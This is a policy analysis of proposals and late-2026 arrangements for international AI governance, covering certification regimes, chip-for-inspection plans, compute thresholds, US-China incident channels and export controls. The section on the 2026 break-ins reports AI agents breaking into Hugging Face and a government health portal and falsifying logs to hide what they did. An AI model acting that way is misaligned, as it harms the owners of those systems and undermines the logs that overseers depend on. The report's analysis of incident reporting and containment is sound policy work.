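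Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It reviews countries' controls and publicly lists the countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business with them as riskier.

**The import ban.** The ban covers goods made with AI from an uncertified state, even if the goods themselves are made elsewhere. Suppose a factory in a certified state designs pumps with a model from an uncertified one. Other members would have to refuse the pumps, even though the factory's own government had met every standard. The factory would then have a good reason to switch AI suppliers, so the ban would put pressure on developers that no member can inspect. But customs officers couldn't tell from a pump which model helped to design it, so they would have to rely on company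 records. Trade law may also limit what they can refuse.

**Losing certification.** *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains that a state can fail certification because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them. If a certified state dismissed most of its inspectors, the organisation could withdraw the certificate. Careful and careless developers in that country would then both lose their foreign customers, just as Mexico's airlines lost the chance to open new routes to the United States.

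A certificate also requires a pass mark, which ICAO's audit scores do not. After more than 25 years of ICAO audits, states average 69%. A pass mark of 80% for AI might exclude much of the world, while 50% might be too low to reassure anyone. Members would probably want warnings and partial restrictions before a full ban.

Governments may not want to give up trade with a state that has lost its certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, enforcing the trade bans should become a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would then risk its own certificate. This would reverse the usual problem of getting states to act together on enforcement, because members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the bans.

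This is a clever answer, though it assumes the organisation would withdraw certificates from powerful states. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to refuse goods made with American models, which many of their companies use. Those members might prefer to ignore the decision.

### Who would join, and who would vote

The threat works only if members buy enough of a state's exports. Suppose a state exports $100 billion a year of goods that use its own AI, at a 10% profit, and meeting the standards would cost it $4 billion a year. If members buy 20% of these exports, staying out costs the state $2 billion a year in lost profit, so it stays out. If they buy 60%, staying out costs $6 billion, so it does better by joining. The break-even share is 40%, and a ban on chip exports to the state would lower it.

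Trager and colleagues think a few major players could start the organisation and their trade policies would draw in others. The founders would need to include at least one very large market, and probably more. The United States and China are instead building separate partnerships, according to Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase*.

Trager and colleagues also propose that the organisation, or a separate body, share safe AI technology and its benefits with developing countries, and that both frontier and non-frontier states sit on the board. They describe the trade bans in much more detail than the sharing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same imbalance, which has drawn complaints for decades.

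The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, also suggests peer review of national regulators, with market consequences for members that fail. But its proposal would give much more power to states with leading companies. Companies would be members, and states together would have twice as many votes as the non-state members. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts.

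Suppose ten companies qualify, six of them American and four Chinese, and each has one vote. The two governments would then share 20 votes, 12 for the United States and eight for China. Together, the American government and American companies would hold 18 of the 30 votes. Small states would add a vote each, but China would have little reason to let such a body judge its regulators.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also starts from FATF, where she chaired a group on risk. She proposes that panels of public and private experts assess both companies and states. The panels would judge results, because she expects detailed technical requirements to become obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and violators would face steadily harsher consequences.

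Her main argument for this model is speed. FATF did not have to wait decades for states to ratify a treaty, and more than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrency. She is not a neutral judge, because she helped build the system. Adopting a rule is also easier than enforcing it. Still, FATF shows that governments will change their laws to protect their access to foreign banks, even without a treaty.

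### Chips in return for inspection

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024. His plan uses advanced chips as the reward for accepting oversight:

- National regulators would supervise the largest training runs. Developers would first have to give notice of a run, and later might need approval before training and again before release.
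- An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. It would begin with shared tests of frontier models and work up to audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and access.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

The same incentive would apply inside each country, since a developer that refused oversight could not collect enough chips for a frontier training run.

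The chips agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Suppliers would record each change of owner, and auditors would check a random sample. Suppose a country has registered 50,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. An auditor who checks 200 at random has about an 87% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If the country moved only 50, the chance falls to about 18%, but 50 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

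Auditors could also send randomly chosen chips a calculation to complete by a deadline. A chip that misses the deadline may be occupied by an undeclared training run. Auditors learn whether the chip is in use without seeing what it is running, which protects the developer's secrets.

Belfield argues that the nuclear comparison suits chips because so few companies can make them. Each of the sensitive dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Frontier training also needs huge, visible data centres. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he expects another 10,000-fold increase to be possible by 2030. A training run that large would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear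 power plants produce.

He accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if more computation stopped producing better models, if better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. The plan is also vulnerable to theft, because a state that stole a finished model could use it without having the chips to train one. When he wrote, no company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal groups.

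An uncertified state could lose access to chips under either this plan or the one by Trager and colleagues. But an import ban takes away trade that states already have, while a chips agreement can offer relief to states already under export controls.

That offer has value only if suppliers are willing to sell. A rule against selling to uncertified states does not oblige anyone to sell to certified ones. If China accepted inspections and the United States still refused to supply Chinese companies, China would have the same complaint as states that accepted full nuclear safeguards but could not buy enrichment technology. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint project, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to large companies or single states. But states outside the alliance would be submitting to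 inspection while their rivals pooled resources to stay ahead.

### A narrow core and an access bargain

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, divides AI governance into three layers:

- Binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.
- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover shared tests, formats for reporting incidents, and recognition of one another's assessments.
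- States would decide everything else for themselves, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

The binding rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations that also showed abilities well beyond earlier systems. Stauffacher thinks rivals would find the rules easier to accept because they would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models.

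His precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra capital, closer supervision and plans for orderly failure at banks whose collapse would endanger the global system, and kept control over the rest of banking. They chose these banks by combining size and other measures with judgement, much as he would combine a compute threshold with evidence of ability.

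The comparison is a better argument for a narrow scope than for a binding treaty. The Basel Committee, which writes international bank standards, has no power to impose them, so each country puts them into its own law. Governments also had a strong domestic reason to adopt them, because they had just paid to rescue their own banks.

Stauffacher wants safety duties and access commitments in a single bargain, negotiated through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although his three layers seem to leave access aside. He argues that most countries will refuse binding rules on extreme risks if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He takes the idea of a single bargain from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admits that many developing countries think the article has delivered too little. He says the AI version must be "real,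 funded, and early".

He suggests three ways to provide access. Countries could adapt open models to their own languages and needs, share regional computing centres, and use open models that development banks help to maintain, such as Switzerland's Apertus. Only the regional centres would need large numbers of chips, so a supplier such as State A in the earlier example could agree to much of this while giving up little. However, open models would make the binding rules harder to enforce if their abilities crossed the threshold, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

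Stauffacher asks the UN's scientific panel on AI to review the threshold, but this would not involve inspecting laboratories. The voluntary layer could begin immediately, as he recommends. The binding layer would have to wait for the access bargain, so a dispute over money or computing centres could delay it, as the dispute over vaccines has delayed the Pandemic Agreement.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, also treats access as important. Staff from Chinese institutes did most of the writing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the project, had also worked on the certification plan by Trager and colleagues. The report calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with joint tests of frontier models, disclosure of safety incidents, and regular updates to standards. Major economies would begin by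 accepting one another's test results in high-risk fields.

These measures rely on encouragement and carry no penalty for states that stay out. The report makes equal development a foundation of the system and criticises export controls, which it says have failed to stop AI from spreading and may hurt the countries that impose them. If the controls are ineffective, access to chips is a poor incentive, because easing them would do little for China. Beijing's continued objections, however, suggest that the controls do hurt China.

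### Safety without an access bargain

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and risk management. A network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Access is not among these main duties, and global inequality is outside the paper's scope. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives for joining as a separate process that would support the agreement.

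A pause is a much stronger power than any that ICAO or the nuclear safety convention has. It would also make the choice of threshold very contentious, and the proposals they review differ enormously:

| Source of the threshold | Training calculations |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | 10²³ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act, for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
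| Stauffacher | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ |

By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ calculations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, while Stauffacher's would not have covered GPT-4. Some proposals add further limits. Bilge, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ calculations and would ban any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

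Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree in advance on warning signs rather than a fixed limit on the speed of development. These would be signs such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both sides would slow or stop specified work. The two governments would not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military use.

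One objection is that either side might continue in secret. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Wagman agrees that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that detection only has to be likely enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make complying the better choice.

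Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 to a state. If the chance of detection is 30%, the state gains 7 on average before any penalty, so the penalty must be more than about 23 to deter it. If the chance of detection is 70%, a penalty of just over 4 is enough. Better monitoring therefore reduces the penalty needed. But if a government believes that winning the race would give it a permanent lead, the gain may be far larger than any penalty it could face.

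Trade restrictions would be a weak penalty here, because the United States already denies China the most advanced chips. The more natural penalty is for the other side to resume the work it had paused. That requires no access rules, but it works only if the other side discovers the cheating before the cheater is too far ahead. In her May article, Wagman also argued that a US-China understanding would not be enough without a broader coalition such as the G20.

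*How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, separates safety from access most explicitly. Its proposal would keep export controls, open-source AI and access to advanced American models out of the technical talks. Experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing risks in cybersecurity, biology and nuclear weapons. Neither government would make binding commitments, although the exchange might later grow into a wider network.

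This proposal is close to what the technical committees did at Chicago, without the treaty that followed. It requires so little that neither side has much reason to refuse, but it gives them no remedy if the other side ignores the advice.

A duty to report accidents would go a little further. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for incidents such as stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks or a serious loss of control. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, also proposes starting small, with an agreement on AI escaping human control. She compares the threat to an alien invasion, which might persuade governments to put their quarrels aside, but this assumes that they believe in the threat, and some don't.

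| Proposal | What would bind states | Who would check | Place of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Standards for national regulation | A new international organisation | Lost by uncertified states |
| Belfield | Rules on large training runs | A new international agency | Chips only for certified states |
| Wagman, May 2026 | Shared norms, as in FATF | Public and private experts | Market access for compliance |
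| Stauffacher | Rules on extreme risks | UN panel reviews the threshold | In the same bargain |
| World Internet Conference | Mostly voluntary measures | Joint tests | Equal development as a foundation |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold | Network of safety institutes | Outside the main duties |
| Wagman, September 2026 | Pauses after agreed warning signs | Embedded evaluators could help | Outside the trigger for a pause |
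| MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing | Experts compare methods | Kept out of the talks |

### Bill Gates's international body

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a new international AI organisation in an essay on 26 August 2026. Thairath Online's *Bill Gates Warns the World Is Unprepared for the AI Era* (2026) gives the essay's title as "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." According to the Reuters interview in The Indian Express' *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas*, the organisation would combine elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and ozone-layer agreements. Axios reports that he also wants new national institutions to coordinate AI policy on security, jobs, education, tax and health.

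Gates thinks the United States should be the first to restrict the release of dangerous models. He believes China might then do the same and the rest of the world would follow. He also wants countries to monitor whether AI can design molecules for biological attacks. He says this monitoring would not hold back any company.

His three models treat access differently. Nuclear exporters require safeguards before they sell, while the Chicago Convention left commercial rights to other agreements. The Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and has a fund to help poorer members replace them. An AI body could not copy all three, because its founders would have to decide whether to restrict trade with non-members and whether to help poorer members.

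When Reuters asked Gates about a body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, he called debating institutional models "a silly conversation". He wants governments to settle first which findings should lead to action. That order makes sense for the safety rules, but the choice of institutional model also decides who pays and who can refuse to join.

### Where the historical comparisons break down

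Several of these proposals use aviation as a model for standards and audits. Trager and colleagues borrow the idea of checking states, and the World Internet Conference cites the Chicago Convention for common standards and continuous oversight. Stauffacher mentions aviation only to say that bank regulation is a closer match. None of these proposals uses aviation to argue for leaving access out, so the only support for that argument is the history.

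The delegates at Chicago could draft their technical annexes quickly because engineers already agreed on much of what made flying safe. By contrast, Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model testing as an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

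Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test of that dangerous ability, but may not be dangerous even if it passes. Answering questions about biology, for example, is different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing evidence, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, which is much harder to do with the tests now available.

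Jurisdictional certification avoids part of this problem. An outside body can check whether a regulator has legal powers, qualified staff and access to the models, even if scientists disagree about the tests. But it could certify a well-run regulator that uses tests of little value.

A government can inspect or refuse a foreign aircraft when it lands or a foreign ship when it docks, but a developer can offer an AI model over the internet from a data centre on another continent. The customer's government can still forbid local companies to buy the service, which would matter to a developer that needs the revenue. It can do much less about a copied model that someone runs privately. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that using a model takes far less computing power than building one, so many companies and states can run advanced systems once they obtain them.

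This helps explain why Belfield and Wagman disagree about the nuclear comparison. Belfield likes it because frontier training needs scarce chips and enormous buildings. Wagman rejects it because private companies develop AI on commercial networks that already span the world. Belfield's argument is stronger for training, and Wagman's is stronger for what happens after release. Even Belfield's advantage may shrink, since Stauffacher warns that capable models are moving onto smaller devices outside the large data centres.

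**Updating thresholds.** The World Internet Conference points out that international negotiations take years, while AI changes in months or weeks. A compute threshold can become outdated even if nobody breaks it. If developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. A procedure like ICAO's, in which silence counts as consent, could allow such changes without new ratifications.

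Bill Gates said in September that a global AI framework would be harder to reach than the Cold War limits on nuclear weapons, according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Says Global AI Framework May Be Harder Than Cold War*. He noted that small groups with AI can now do things that once required a large state, so an agreement would have to cover many more people than the old arms treaties did.

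These differences weaken the aviation model more for enforcement than for negotiation. Governments can stop a foreign airline at the border, but they have no comparable control over software except through the chips and data centres that run it. The negotiation still depends on what each government would gain or lose from access rules, as in the earlier example with three states.

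## What governments have agreed on AI by late 2026

Governments have not adopted any of these proposals. No treaty binds both the United States and China to safety standards for frontier AI, and so far the two have mainly promised to warn each other about serious incidents. Both countries have done much more about access. The United States decides which American chips China may buy, leads a group of states that protects AI supply chains, and has made separate deals with favoured buyers. China has founded its own international organisation.

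### The break-ins of 2026

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

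The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A strict reporting deadline would not have helped during that week, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. Containing the agents and keeping logs they could not alter would have helped more.

The Australian case gave a foreign government a direct interest in how an American company controls its agents. The same could easily happen between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was a likely reason for one government to notify the other.

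### A channel for warnings

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. At the White House in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

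The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of what the channel would need to work. It gave no starting date and did not settle which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek account, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In Triolo's view, each government would first have to make its own big AI developers tell it about serious accidents. The two sides could then settle how bad an accident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

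Suppose an AI agent being tested in Shanghai gets into a hospital network in Ohio. The developer would have to notice and tell the Chinese authorities, who would have to decide that the case was serious enough to report to the United States. American officials would need enough technical detail to find the agent and shut it out, but the developer might not want to reveal how its system works. A telephone line between two ministries would help only with the last and easiest step, passing the information on.

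Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about which incidents should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much more likely to work for accidents, because a government has good reason to quickly explain an accident it detects and to stay silent about an attack it ordered.

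The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Until then the two governments had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

### Did the November talks take place?

The U.S.-China dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Its name uses "super intelligence" because the Trump administration prefers that term to "artificial intelligence".

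China and the United States differ on which meeting was their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first had taken place during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US administration described the November session as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

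US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the deadline. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, or whether the two governments consider the summit a replacement for it.

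The summit produced two new promises, both vague. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major military action.

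This promise is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House published the earlier promise, while the evidence for the new one is Bessent's description of a private conversation.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. However, he said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while China wants the United Nations to have the central role. Even if the two governments agree on the content of the guardrails, they may disagree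 about whether other states should have a say in them.

### Joint testing and the EU's rules

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, handling of different languages and tendency to invent answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters for any treaty that requires one country to accept another's tests. Later exercises covered more languages and then agents, including the risk that an agent leaks private data or helps with fraud.

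In late 2024, the American and British institutes also tested some models together before release, including OpenAI's o1, using access the companies gave voluntarily. Such joint testing is useful preparation for a technical layer, much as the draft annexes were at Chicago, but no country has to take part or act on a bad result.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, whose duties for *general-purpose models* (models that can perform many different tasks) began to apply in August 2025. All developers of such models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model exceeds the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, its developer must also:

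- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and attack.

These rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

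The EU enforces its AI rules much as ports enforce ship safety, by setting conditions for entry. This gives it influence over American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent. But the AI Act leaves out military uses and exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a break-in during the test of an unreleased model. The rules are binding standards for one large market rather than an international agreement, since other governments have no vote on them and the EU can weaken them by itself.

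### American chips for Chinese buyers

In October 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced AI chips and the machines for making their own. Later rules closed gaps in these limits. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the limits, saying Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

The H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies had ordered few. Bessent said this was because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. He is a member of the US government, which sets the export controls, so he has some interest in presenting them as a success.

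Export controls originally covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. A company in Shanghai that could not import the best chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

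China can also withhold minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. He acknowledged that China would then make its own. If he stops the remaining sales, the United States will have fewer chip exports to offer China in return for accepting safety rules. The few H200 orders suggest that China may already value the offer less than it would have in 2022.

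### Two groups with some of the same members

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chip factories to energy and data centres. The first partners included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The State Department said the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. It said the aim was not to isolate any country.

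On 15 November 2026 some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) gives the State Department's list of signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some reports counted nine governments because they relied on the *Financial Times*, whose list, as reported in NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, leaves out Singapore. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

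The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power grids and computer networks that the industry relies on. They will draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. These commitments concern the security of the technology, not the safety of AI models, so the declaration would not stop a member's company from releasing a dangerous model.

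Membership also does not guarantee India a supply of chips. NDTV points out that India will still have to build its own industry and secure minerals. The main benefit of membership may be that Washington considers India a trusted partner when deciding on export licences.

China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration the day after the signing and said it opposed closed, exclusive groups in AI. China had set up its own group in July, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos among the members. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries.

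Under its founding agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi called it a response to the Global South, where many governments want better access to AI. These aims cover both layers, but they are too general to oblige a member to test a model or to give another member computing power. For now WAICO's importance is mostly political, though it could develop such rules later, as ICAO did from its draft annexes.

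### Kazakhstan's place in both

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Shanghai agreement, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the conference that followed and said WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Mint lists Kazakhstan among the countries that joined the Pax Silica Declaration at the group's 2026 summit.

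The United States has reportedly warned governments that they cannot join both frameworks. Kazakhstan's membership suggests that Washington does not enforce this strictly or makes exceptions for countries it needs. Kazakhstan has large mineral reserves and borders both Russia and China, so the backers of both frameworks have reason to court it. Kazakhstan wants American chips, and in November 2025 it announced a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia technology.

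A country can easily belong to both groups as long as neither requires much of its members. That could change for Kazakhstan if it signed the San Francisco Declaration; it was not among the first ten signatories. Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border without normal customs checks. A serious promise to stop chip smuggling would require Kazakhstan to monitor trade with Russia, a fellow member of WAICO. It would then probably have to choose between the two groups, at least on the most advanced chips.

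The Netherlands is trying to keep similar freedom. It has joined Pax Silica, but it also issued a joint statement with China supporting international rules on military AI and continued talks on export controls. Its foreign minister opposed an American bill to further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which gives the Dutch government more bargaining power than most.

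These overlapping memberships could help a future safety agreement, because a state in both groups could accept common safety rules without appearing to change sides. If states had to choose one group, rules written in either would exclude the other's members.

### Chips and data centres, one country at a time

The clearest bilateral fallback so far is the agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025. They planned a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others.

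In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Both had to meet American security and reporting requirements.

The terms resemble those of the nuclear 123 agreements. The Emirates could offer money and cheap energy, but a poorer country that wanted chips would find it hard to promise an equal investment in the United States.

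Even the Emirates cannot be sure of the arrangement. On 20 November 2026, five days after the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. He did not say whether this covered existing projects. An export licence is a national decision and does not come with the year's notice that protects airlines under most air services agreements.

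### Which layer is further ahead?

| Arrangement | Layer | Participants | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Technical | EU | Binding in one market |
| Joint tests by safety institutes | Technical | Ten founding members | Voluntary |
| Incident channel | Technical | US and China | Announced, not operating in mid-November |
| Human control of military decisions | Technical | US and China | Not in any written statement |
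| Chip export controls | Access | US | Binding national rules |
| Abu Dhabi data-centre deal | Access | US and UAE | Chip licences granted |
| San Francisco Declaration | Access | Ten governments at first | Working groups planned |
| WAICO | Both | 29 founding members | Founding agreement signed |

The access layer is further advanced, because governments already use it to decide who gets chips. It is ahead partly because a supplier can restrict exports on its own, while an incident channel is useless until both sides agree on how to use it. But the access layer consists of one country's export rules, deals with particular buyers, and groups whose members have made few firm promises, so it is not a general agreement either.

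In aviation, the Chicago Convention came first and bilateral deals followed. In AI, the United States introduced chip controls in 2022 and reached an agreement with the United Arab Emirates in 2025, but governments still have no general treaty on safety standards. This is the reverse of the order in aviation, if weaker texts are not counted.

Two such texts came before the Emirati deal. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, recognised in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no standards. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no tests or security rules for frontier models. China has not signed it.

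Common standards already existed when states made the early air agreements, so pairs of states did not have to write their own airworthiness rules. Chip deals have no international safety standard to build on, so the supplier writes the conditions. These mostly address the supplier's main worries, smuggling and theft, and a buyer can meet them without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

Early deals on access may also weaken interest in a general agreement, as the Bermuda deal probably did for air routes. The Emirates would not gain any chips by joining a safety treaty now. But negotiators would have one less subject to argue about if the treaty did not have to settle the Emirates' chip supply. The United States could also add safety conditions when it renews licences, which would spread common rules without a treaty, though only among its customers.

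### Can safety talks stay out of the contest?

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American proposals on AI safety are a way to hold China back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on China's chip purchases. The state-run *Global Times* called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

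Amodei doesn't speak for the US government, but the suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that began while China had worse chips would tend to preserve the American lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent has publicly said much the same, describing the agreement on military AI as unrelated to competition and saying that American companies must keep their lead.

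Chow reports that former US officials support the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read these comments too, which gives them another reason for caution, and they may decide to share as little as possible.

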